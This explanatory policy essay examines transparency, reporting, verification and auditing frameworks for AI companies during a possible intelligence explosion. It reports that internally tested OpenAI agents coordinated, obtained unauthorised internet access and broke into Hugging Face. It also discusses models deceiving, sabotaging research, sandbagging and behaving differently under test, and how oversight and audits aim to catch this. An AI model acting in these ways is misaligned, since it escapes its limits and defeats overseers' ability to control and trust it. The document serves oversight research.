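# Transparency and accountability frameworks for AI under Singularity scenarios: what they would need to guarantee

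## Singularity scenarios and the meaning of transparency and accountability

The technological Singularity is a hypothesised point at which technological growth becomes too fast for humans to control. In its most widely discussed version, AI systems take over improving AI, each generation builds a better successor, and years of progress happen in months or less, an acceleration researchers call an intelligence explosion. A transparency and accountability framework for such a period would be the rules and institutions that let people outside an AI company learn what the company was doing, judge it, and act on that judgement while they could still affect the outcome.

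### Origins of the idea

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good, a British mathematician, wanted this to happen, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. But he wrote that the machine would be the last invention people needed to make only if it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

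Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quoted that passage and drew a bleaker conclusion. He used "Singularity" for the point at which people must discard their existing models of the world, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected the triggering event to surprise people, perhaps even the researchers involved, in which case an outside regulator would have no warning either. He also thought prohibition futile, because each advance brings such a large economic and military advantage that banning it only ensures someone else gets there first.

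Good and Vinge offered no measurable quantity in their arguments. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published in September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues try to supply one. The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, two of the companies whose conduct is at issue. They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. They concede that turning this definition into a precise test remains future work. The definition concerns a rate of change and leaves aside whether machines "wake up", which Vinge had thought possible.

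### The feedback loop and the returns to research effort

AI systems that are good at AI research enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a developer can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

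The AI research workforce could be very large. By their estimate, OpenAI alone has enough computing hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model produces) a day. Models in one benchmark produced about 500,000 tokens on each research task of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's hardware could do some 20 million researcher-days of work every day, though this figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, employ thousands of human researchers. The comparison holds only if AI systems reach expert level and cost about as much to run as current ones.

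Discoveries become harder to make as researchers use up the easy ones, so a huge workforce does not by itself make progress accelerate. The balance between workforce growth and this rising difficulty is called the "returns to research effort", written r. If r is below 1, the rising difficulty outweighs workforce growth and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant rate. If r is above 1, workforce growth outweighs the difficulty and progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1.

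The underlying model is short. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the effective amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ measures how much additional labour adds to output and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. After full automation E grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Substituting for E, the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ exceeds β, and r is simply λ divided by β.

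Chan and colleagues take their values from Ho and Whitfill, who in 2025 estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research, with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging across the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. A tenfold increase in pace needs about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for gains in training efficiency from software alone, nine doublings take about 17 months, compared with more than 40 at a constant pace. By then, progress that takes a year at the present pace would take about five weeks.

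This result depends on full automation, on r staying where it is, and on nothing else slowing progress. The estimates of r are also weak. Their 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill's data come from years in which computing hardware grew quickly, and some of the gains they credit to software may have needed that hardware, which would make the true r lower. They measured labour by the number of people publishing papers in a field, which could bias the estimates in either direction. Most estimates also omit improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and including them could raise r. Physical limits must eventually push r below 1, but nobody knows how much progress would come first.

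Four frictions could stop or slow the loop. One is diminishing returns, which r measures. Another is compute, the hardware and processing that research depends on. The limited data suggest that software alone could not drive an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it might if researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Chan and colleagues call this evidence mixed. They discuss data together with compute, and say that internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress past 2028, though models can learn from their own checked attempts in mathematics and coding.

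Tasks that are hard to automate could also slow AI progress. A theoretical analysis by Davidson and colleagues, covering both hardware and software, found that automating other tasks fast enough could in principle overcome this bottleneck, but no one has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate. Time-consuming processes could slow progress too, above all training runs, which can last three months or more.

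According to the paper, the productivity gains from automated research have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, although newer systems are probably approaching it. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI completed 26% of the company's research work with only high-level human supervision, far short of the full automation that the calculation assumes.

### Transparency, accountability, verification and enforceability

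Political debate often treats transparency and accountability as synonyms. Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complained that accountability had come to resemble a dustbin of good intentions, and proposed a narrow definition that an observer can test against the facts. He defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a superior. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, which can include legal penalties, a minister's resignation or public disgrace. Without the possibility of consequences, the actor is only providing information.

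Publishing an essay about its safety practices does not make an AI company accountable by Bovens's definition, however candid the essay is. The company was free not to write the essay and addressed it to nobody in particular, and nobody is entitled to question the company about it.

Transparency means giving a stated audience the information it needs to judge an actor's conduct. The audience matters because a regulator may need details that the public should not have. Verification means confirming a claim without relying on the word of the party making it. Enforceability is the ability to make an actor comply, or to penalize it by more than it gains from breaking the rule.

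Each of these can exist where the other three are missing:

- Transparency: a company voluntarily publishes the share of its research that AI carries out. No forum can question the figure, outsiders have no means of checking it, and the company can stop publishing whenever it likes.
- Accountability: an ombudsman questions an agency in private, accepts its account on trust and criticises it to parliament. The public learns nothing and nobody tests the account. The agency may suffer for the criticism, but the ombudsman cannot order a remedy.
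- Verification: an auditor compares a company's record of its training runs with its electricity meters and reports only to the managers who commissioned the work. The claim has passed a real test, with no wider audience and no consequence.
- Enforceability: a government can order a data centre to halt a particular job. It could use that power in secret, on the strength of a rumour, without explaining itself to anyone.

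The separation matters in practice because a binding law can still leave outsiders uninformed. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, found key limitations in the European Union's duty to report serious AI incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* urges regulators to interpret the duty according to its purpose, so that serious incidents do not go unreported.

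### Strict guarantees and probabilistic assurance

A strict guarantee rules out a failure, given stated assumptions, while probabilistic assurance makes the failure less likely, preferably by a measured amount. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that computer code meets its specification, can provide a strict guarantee that an error will not occur, assuming the specification is right and the hardware works.

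Suppose an inspector draws 300 entries at random from a company's log of training runs and finds all of them accurate. If one entry in a hundred were false, a sample of that size would contain no false entries only about one time in twenty, so the inspector can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%. But she cannot rule out a false entry elsewhere in the log, and sampling the log cannot detect a run that the company never recorded.

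A framework for an intelligence explosion would contain both kinds of promise. A statute can strictly guarantee parts of a procedure, such as an inspector's right of entry or the requirement that a named officer sign a report, but it cannot guarantee that the inspector will recognise a dangerous flaw in a system more capable than she is. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related point about technical research in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They consider it unrealistic to judge safety research by whether it guarantees that a future "superintelligent" AI will share human values. They argue that the field has already produced many usable ideas if it is judged by whether it makes accidents less likely. The same standard suits oversight, provided its advocates state what it does not cover.

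### The case for a special framework

Under accountability in Bovens's sense, actors explain their conduct after the fact, and expecting to do so encourages them to behave well beforehand. The case for requiring more than this begins with the worry that, in an intelligence explosion, the explanation would come too late or reach nobody able to assess it. That case has four premises, some more secure than others.

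Developers use their strongest systems internally before releasing them. Much of the evidence about an approaching intelligence explosion would therefore exist only inside the companies, and Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover internal research use or do not specify what to report. Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues in remarks republished by the advocacy group Encode that extra barriers to public release would lengthen the time companies hold advanced models that independent experts cannot examine. Internal use already creates risks outside the company. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which the company was testing internally and meant to keep isolated from one another, coordinated, obtained unauthorised internet access and broke into the AI company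 Hugging Face.

AI may also change faster than legislatures can pass laws. If AI progress were ten times faster than it is now, a bill that took two years to pass would span twenty years of progress at today's pace. *Radical Optionality*, a paper also available on LawAI's site, argues that governments need years to build the capacity to govern transformative AI and so cannot wait until the technology exists. This problem does not depend entirely on r, since legislatures are already slow relative to AI development. But a whole technological era would pass between a bill's first and last readings only if progress accelerated.

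In Singularity scenarios, AI systems also increasingly review other AI systems. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to spot problems and lose the expertise to do so, while making oversight by AI systems reliable is still an unsolved problem.

The last premise, that checks on power may fail, is the most conjectural. Courts, rival companies and foreign governments can restrain an actor only if it cannot vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre them, and Chan and colleagues fear that an explosion could give an actor that advantage. They also say this might not happen, because AI might become superhuman in a few fields long before it does so in general, and capabilities might spread too quickly for any one actor to pull far ahead.

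Together, the premises support arrangements that cover internal use of AI, are in place before they are needed, and do not depend entirely on AI judgement or the good faith of whoever is in charge. The premises do not establish that an intelligence explosion will occur. The argument requires only a large enough chance of one to justify preparing, and critics dispute that the chance is that large.

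### Is the scenario too speculative to govern by?

Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a "normal" technology that, like electricity, will be transformative but only slowly, because organisations take decades to adapt. Nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, electric dynamos had barely affected productivity statistics. The gains came only when factory owners redesigned their buildings around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor reject scenarios of sudden takeoff. They think AI research is more likely to become gradually more automated than to reach a single moment when recursive self-improvement begins, with AI systems designing and building their own successors.

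They also object to how people turn such scenarios into policy. AI catastrophe has no precise model and no record of past cases like the one insurers use to price car accidents, so estimates of its probability are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom based on these estimates is acting on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Some restrictions might also do harm. For example, limiting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate the market and create single points of failure.

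They returned to the subject in a May 2026 essay, which the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) introduces. Stephen Downes, a commentator who does not really agree with the essay, summarises its case as three complaints: extraordinary interventions restrict activity because of harms that are anticipated but not yet seen, limit the liberty of actors who are not directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government.

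The two camps are closer on the speed of research than they appear. The model in Chan and colleagues also has no sudden jump. Each doubling comes somewhat sooner than the one before, and the pace reaches tenfold after 17 months. The camps disagree mainly about deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that benefits and risks arise mainly when organisations put AI to use, so even very fast progress in methods would change the world slowly. This argument is strong for hospitals and factories but weaker for a company that automates its own research, because the company can adopt what it invents without persuading anyone else. The break-in at Hugging Face also showed that systems in internal testing can do harm outside the company before any product has spread.

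The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a direct reply to the 2025 essay, disputes the idea that policymakers can give low priority to risks they class as "speculative", or wait to address a danger until it is immediate. Waiting is a problem here because preparations may take longer than the warning period. But the reply does not resolve the complaint about probabilities, since nobody can yet say how much an inspector's checks reduce the chance of catastrophe, even if she can measure how often they catch a false log entry.

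The dispute hardly matters for visibility. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call improved transparency "unconditionally helpful" for reducing risk, and they list transparency requirements, adverse-event reporting and whistleblower protection among the policies worth adopting whatever the future of AI. Reporting would also make the scenario less speculative. Chan and colleagues need to know how companies divide their research spending among people, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers in order to estimate r properly, and only the companies have those figures. If the reports showed that r was well below 1, they would weaken the case for emergency powers.

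Advocates of a special framework also want some measures that fall outside this common ground. Powers to halt a company's computing and limits on how fast it may increase capabilities restrict freedom in the way the critics object to, and a general appeal to openness cannot justify them. Narayanan and Kapoor sensibly suggest that policymakers should prefer measures that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them proved false.

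### Eight conditions

The demands are scattered across the policy proposals, the legal commentary and the theory of accountability. The eight conditions below group them in a way, and in an order, not taken from Chan and colleagues or any other single source. They start with what outsiders must know, then cover who must answer and how quickly, and end with what would hold between governments.

1. Outsiders can see what matters. Chan and colleagues want standardised reports on how far AI has automated research, how fast AI is progressing and how companies oversee the systems they use internally.
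2. Someone independent can check a company's claims. Their proposals include outside evaluation before internal use and auditors who work inside certain companies.
3. Disclosure does not add to the danger. The same authors want some work to take place on isolated networks, to prevent the escape of sensitive research and of model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained system. A reporting duty should not undo that protection.
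4. Named people still answer for decisions. Bovens's definition requires an actor who can explain and justify conduct, which becomes harder to find as AI systems take on more of the research.
5. Oversight acts in time. Emergency plans and ways of pausing particular research jobs have to exist before an acceleration starts.
6. The rules bind. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI judges that voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient" and asks for mandatory incident reporting, with powers to investigate.
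7. The overseers answer to someone. A badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one, as Chan and colleagues warn.
8. Rival states can verify an agreement. Otherwise Vinge's objection stands, and a country that restrains its own developers has no way of knowing whether it has merely given the lead to somebody else.

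## What outsiders would need to see inside AI companies

Before outsiders can judge an AI company's conduct, they need visibility into how it does its research: which tasks AI systems carry out, how fast the work moves, what the systems may do without permission and who supervises them. Companies mostly publish system cards, which set out one model's test results and safeguards at each major release. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, criticises such documents for leaving out how a company organises its research and how much of it the company has passed to AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. A company could use an unreleased model for months to redesign its training methods and still publish a complete system card for every product it sold.

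*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) decides what belongs in a report by the task a model performs. A model counts as internally deployed if it does "privileged" work such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining the company's core infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. Older definitions cover only models that nobody outside the company can use, so a model would drop out of the reports on the day of its release, even though it might still be writing the code for its successor.

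Outsiders may see less of AI companies' work as the models improve. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep such models internal and a fifth expected public release. Those who expected secrecy mostly argued that a release would help competitors, or that companies would gain more from using scarce computing hardware for their own research than for serving customers. Those who expected release cited the companies' constant need for revenue and investment.

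### Three purposes of reporting

In their September paper, Chan and colleagues call for standardised reports to governments and outside auditors. The reports would help them judge how likely an intelligence explosion is, detect its onset and understand the risks to oversight.

To judge how likely a Singularity scenario is, officials need evidence on the frictions that could slow the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. They also need a breakdown of research spending to estimate r, the returns to research effort. On compute, the open question is how much researchers can learn from small experiments, so it would help to know how often small-scale results hold up in full-size training runs.

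To detect the onset, officials need to know both how much of the research is automated, measured as the fraction of contributions that AI systems produce, and how fast it is progressing, which they could track through improvements in algorithmic efficiency. Neither measure is much use alone, because each can rise without the other. If automation rises but progress doesn't speed up, something that AI cannot yet do is probably holding the research back. Faster progress without more automation may simply be the result of the company buying more chips.

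For oversight, Chan and colleagues ask how a company decides to expand internal use of a research system, where such systems influence high-stakes decisions, how people supervise them, and what incidents the systems have caused. The answers would mostly describe procedures, so a regulator would have to read them and ask questions about them.

### Fourteen metrics

Six months earlier, a smaller team with two of the same authors proposed 14 metrics in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026). The paper rates how easily companies could collect each metric and how sensitive the information would be.

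| Metric | What the company would report | Ease of collection | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research benchmarks | AI scores on tasks such as fixing code or replicating papers | High | Low |
| Comparison trials | Results for AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Oversight red-teaming | Share of staged sabotage attempts that the company's checks catch | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
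| Misalignment tests | Deception, sabotage and cheating by models in test settings | High | Low to moderate |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | High | Low |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Low to moderate | High |
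| Researchers' time | Time spent on coding, experiments and reviewing AI output | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defect reviews | Share of AI output with faults, by level of oversight | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to undermine research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Headcount | Researchers by team and seniority, and the spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
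| Compute use | Split between training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Moderate to high | High |
| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Permission lists | Actions AI systems may take, and the approval each one needs | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

The figures that companies could publish most comfortably are less informative than some of the more sensitive ones. Only benchmark scores and staff surveys are rated simply "low" for sensitivity. Current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and barely test the ability to choose research ideas, while staff can misjudge their own productivity. The two metrics rated simply "high", compute use and AI's part in major decisions, measure what the company actually does.

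Capital share looks like a good compromise, because accountants could calculate it from existing books. The formula is

capital share = (compute costs for research ÷ total research spending) × 100

and the share should rise as AI systems replace paid researchers. But it also rises for other reasons. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on research compute and $2 billion on staff and everything else, a capital share of 75%. If it then doubles its compute budget to pay for a larger training run, the share climbs to 86% although no researcher has handed over any work. The breakdown of compute use would expose the mistake, because the growth would appear under training and not under internal agents. Chan, Padarath and colleagues accordingly recommend reading the metrics in combination.

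Several of the metrics help estimate what the paper calls the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could shrink the gap, since agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not tolerate. Automation could also widen the gap by producing more work than people can examine. Permission lists and subversion incidents help indicate how much oversight a company needs, and the record of researchers' time shows how much it performs. A company that let AI take a larger part in major decisions while its defect rate was climbing should be alarmed, even if it could explain each figure separately.

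The same data could show whether safety research is keeping up with capabilities research. A company can compare the speed-ups its safety and capabilities teams report, or AI performance on the two kinds of task. If the safety teams gained much less, dangerous capabilities would arrive sooner without safeguards speeding up as much.

### Disclosures about internal deployment

Charnock and colleagues ask for fewer statistics and more description. They sort their questions under four headings:

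- Capabilities: how internal models relate to public ones, how far their abilities diverge, and what share of the company's internal AI use runs on them.
- Usage: which tasks the models perform, whether they typically run for seconds or for days without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- Safety mitigations: which monitoring and controls are in place, and whether the company has tried to defeat them.
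- Governance: which uses the company forbids, who has access, and how it responds to worrying behaviour.

They single out four questions as offering the most benefit for the least burden: which behaviours a company monitors and how it plans to respond, how large the gap is between its internal and public capabilities, what safety mitigations are in place, and how humans review changes to the training process. These questions are sensible for assessing whether a company handles its internal models responsibly, but they offer little help in spotting an intelligence explosion. Only the question about human review directly concerns how much of the research AI is doing, and none covers how fast the research is going.

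Charnock and colleagues prefer a standalone report to an extra chapter in a system card, because a report tied to releases could omit ongoing research that doesn't contribute to a particular product. They propose a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's use of its internal models changes significantly. What counts as significant remains open, though they discuss requiring an update whenever a change invalidates the company's last safety case, its written argument that a system is safe enough to use. The wording of that trigger would matter a great deal during an intelligence explosion, because at ten times the present pace of progress, 90 days would contain about two and a half years of today's advances.

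### Automation levels and the companies' own figures

The most widely quoted measure of research automation comes from a scale that researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, published in June 2026. It places each research task on one of six levels, from AL0 to AL5. As Pistillo and colleagues describe them, the levels that matter most for the published figures are these:

- AL0: AI has no involvement.
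- AL3, "AI collaborates": AI does large chunks of the task under close human direction, while people make the decisions and fit the pieces together.
- AL4, "AI leads": AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, while people supervise, correct its course and approve the output.
- AL5: AI works with full autonomy.

AL1 and AL2 are the steps between no involvement and collaboration.

Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. (Chan and colleagues give the starting point as 1% in March.) More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Subtracting the 26% that Claude led leaves at least 64% at AL3, where people still direct the AI closely. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work that the company measured.

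Pistillo and colleagues take the rise to 26% to mean that companies are increasingly handing over important high-level decisions, including safety assessments, but the definition of AL4 does not support a conclusion that strong. AL4 includes human supervision and approval, and its definition does not distinguish safety assessments from routine code repairs. Elsewhere in the report, they acknowledge that people still set the higher-level directions and control the most consequential decisions.

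OpenAI instead publishes a ratio of agent effort to human labour. In November 2026 its research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. It also gives agents' success rates by category of task, using the same list of tasks as Anthropic, but it does not assign automation levels. Google has said that nearly all its work on code, technical design and research ideas uses AI to some degree, a statement that gives no figure for how much. Nobody can convert one company's figure into another's. For example, an agent that spends five days failing at a task adds to OpenAI's ratio but does not necessarily add to the share of work that AI "leads".

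### A closed loop behind a low average

A company-wide percentage also leaves out how the AI-led tasks fit together. Suppose two companies each have 25 lines of research, and every line has four tasks of equal size: choosing an idea, designing an experiment, running it and analysing the result. Each company then has 100 tasks.

In Company A, AI leads all four tasks in one of 25 lines of research, the search for cheaper ways to train models, and people lead the rest. The company accurately reports that AI leads 4% of its research. In Company B, AI runs the experiments in all 25 lines and people do everything else, so the company reports 25%. A regulator who ranked the companies by this figure would send inspectors to Company B, even though people there choose every idea and interpret every result. Company A has a closed loop in which AI picks a question, tests it, interprets the result and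 picks the next question, and the results make the next generation of AI cheaper to produce.

Splitting the figure by type of task would not help her. Company A would report that AI leads 4% each of idea selection, experimental design, running experiments and analysis, and she still could not see the loop. On the same assumptions, a company that reported 26% could have as many as six fully AI-led lines, or none.

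To remedy this, Pistillo and colleagues propose that the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a government body, set up a task force to write a reporting standard. Companies would report the automation level for each category of task and flag any line of research in which AI leads every task. The flag would be more useful if companies also described the subject of the research, because a closed loop that improves training methods feeds back into AI research, while one that improves translation quality may not.

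The proposed standard would also cover the resources that agents can use to pursue research directions without human approval, especially compute for experiments, but also access to training runs and to the tests a company uses to evaluate its models. An automated researcher with a large compute allowance could influence how the company trains and tests the successor model, while an agent that makes code run faster on a chip can make only small operational decisions. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that a company staffed by the world's most brilliant people, but with a hundredth of the compute, would probably make less progress than today's companies do.

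The proposal covers groups of agents as well as single ones. If Company A let each agent spend 0.01% of its compute without asking, each allowance would look trivial, but a thousand agents that pooled theirs would control 10% of the company's compute. In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people's only meaningful role was choosing the research direction, which they may not keep doing for long.

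### Saturation, gaming and inconsistent definitions

Some of these measures are already becoming less informative. By November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, compared with a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. That share can't rise much further, however much the research changes. Charnock and colleagues warn that two benchmarks they recommend, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, may be close to saturation for the strongest models. Ratios of AI effort to human effort have no upper limit, but when the volume of AI work is very large, they give very little indication of who made the important choices. For its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours. They produced 130 billion tokens, which would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read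 full-time.

Automation levels should remain a useful measure for longer, though not indefinitely. Once AI leads nearly every task, the share of tasks at AL4 will no longer distinguish a company whose staff reject a third of the agents' proposals from one whose staff approve them all.

Companies could also skew the numbers they report. Chan, Padarath and colleagues think a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and that individual researchers might play down AI's part in their decisions to protect their reputations. A company could do this without lying. If AI leads 26 of 100 tasks and the company splits each of the other 74 in two, the AI-led share falls from 26% to 15% even though the work hasn't changed. Models can distort results too, since they increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour.

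Charnock and colleagues are less worried about misleading reports. They argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can later hold a published report against them. That will deter false statements that somebody is likely to uncover, but it will do much less to deter a company from counting tasks in a convenient way. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders cannot easily confirm a report without access to the models and the systems around them. They also note that pressure to publish could discourage a company from examining its own practices too closely, in case it finds something it must disclose.

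Definitions differ even among companies that report in good faith. Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for research automation at compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. OpenAI's equivalent "High" threshold is a model that helps every researcher as much as a highly capable mid-career engineer would as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. A company could plausibly cross either threshold well before the other, because Anthropic's concerns the speed of the whole field and OpenAI's concerns the help that each employee gets. "Human review" can also mean anything from a quick glance to a detailed audit.

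A shared list of tasks with fixed weights would prevent the splitting trick, and a common protocol would make surveys comparable. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies hire outside organisations to collect the data. The evaluation group METR has already independently assessed research acceleration at Anthropic. Any set of metrics will still need regular replacement, which is a reason to give the job to a standing body that can revise them, as the Apollo proposal does with CAISSI.

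### Mandatory reporting or red lines

Some researchers want governments to set "red lines", limits on AI capability or autonomy that trigger a major response when a system crosses them. The interviews by Field and colleagues include the main objections to setting red lines and the case for reporting instead.

Of 182 researchers invited to take part in a study, 25 agreed and were interviewed for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees disagreed about red lines, but almost all favoured transparency-based measures.

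Five interviewees clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, often without being asked directly. One said, "I'd rather see mandatory reporting and monitoring than hard red lines". Their main reason was uncertainty about how the technology will develop. A limit fixed now might ban useful work even though little would happen when AI crossed it, or it might come too late to protect anyone. Others doubted that anyone could enforce a ban on "self-improvement", because the term is so vague that it might cover ordinary programming tools.

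A forecasting researcher in the study argued that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the abstract danger behind it. A benchmark score, for example, is easy to check but is not the same thing as an intelligence explosion. This problem also applies to reporting, and every indicator in the proposals above has it to some degree. A poor indicator in a quarterly report misleads readers until someone improves it, whereas the same indicator in a red line could halt a company's research or wrongly allow it to continue.

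The study is better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view. The sample was not random, and ten of the 25 interviewees came through personal networks and recommendations. The first author alone devised the themes, and an AI system sorted interviewees into categories for the charts. The interviews took place before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some of their views.

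Red lines and reporting are compatible. Reporting produces the measurements needed to show when a system has crossed a red line, but reporting alone does not commit anyone to act on what it reveals.

### Disagreements that data may not settle

In July 2025 Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed workshop for researchers, forecasters and policy specialists from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong opinions fell broadly into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards a high degree of automation and very advanced AI, while the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. Both accepted that an intelligence explosion was possible and that it called for some preparation.

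Toner and colleagues warn that better data may not bring the groups together, because they start from different assumptions about how AI research works. If companies report next year that AI leads 60% of their research but the pace of progress has barely changed, people who expect a plateau will say that the remaining 40% contains the hard part and that automating the rest was never going to matter much. People who expect an explosion will reply that these are the figures they would expect shortly before the last obstacle is overcome.

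It is hard to use the metrics to decide between them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that a single human task, such as setting the overall direction of research, could hold back an otherwise automated process. Automating that task might greatly accelerate progress while barely changing the metrics. Most of the proposed indicators also measure automation that has already happened, so a worrying trend might become clear only when little time remained to respond. Toner and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance and difficult to rule out.

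They still want the data. Outsiders now rely almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. The evidence could also do more to narrow the dispute if each side said beforehand what would count against its view. Field and colleagues asked their interviewees roughly that, and 22 of the 25 interviews discuss milestones or evidence that would change the person's view. The most common answers concerned coding, including how long a task AI can complete unaided. One professor wanted to see AI write 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, and a nonprofit researcher was waiting for AI to make researchers ten times as productive. A regulator could collect such predictions before the first reports arrive and compare them with the results.

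## How a company's claims could be independently checked

A regulator who compares researchers' predictions with companies' later reports still needs the reports to be true. Anthropic itself produced the figure for how much of its research Claude leads. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. An outsider can check such a figure in several ways, which differ mostly in what the outsider sees and who decides that.

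### From self-report to embedded evaluation

When a company reports on itself, outsiders can reason only from the numbers it chose to publish. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, began with Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Because coding is only part of research, he applied standard economic models, and inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The estimate depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old. If Claude writes three lines where a person would have written one, much of the eightfold increase is only longer code, and nobody outside Anthropic can inspect the code to check. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

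In an outside review, an independent expert reads the company's report and judges whether its evidence supports its conclusions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, a document on the dangers of the company's models, and decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse questions and a poor framing, so its results were weak evidence of the overall level of risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Such a review is much less likely to expose a false number than a weak argument.

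An auditor sees the records behind the report and chooses which to test. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for a long period, with continuing access to staff and systems. The difference matters most for things an auditor would not know to request. For example, an evaluator who sits among the engineers may hear them mention a training run missing from the company's log.

### Four levels of assurance

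"Audit" can mean anything from two weeks of testing to years of supervision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence to place in an audit.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; an organisation chart and written statements from the company | Runs private tests and interviews key staff |
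| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the models' inner workings; samples of training logs; records of compute use, decisions and past incidents; unredacted safety cases | Repeats some of the company's tests, looks for models that underperform on purpose, and interviews staff across the company |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full inner workings of all models; detailed compute accounts with cryptographic proof of where the data came from | Monitors continuously and examines any area of concern |
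| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The company's systems, hardware and governance in full | Looks for deliberate deception |

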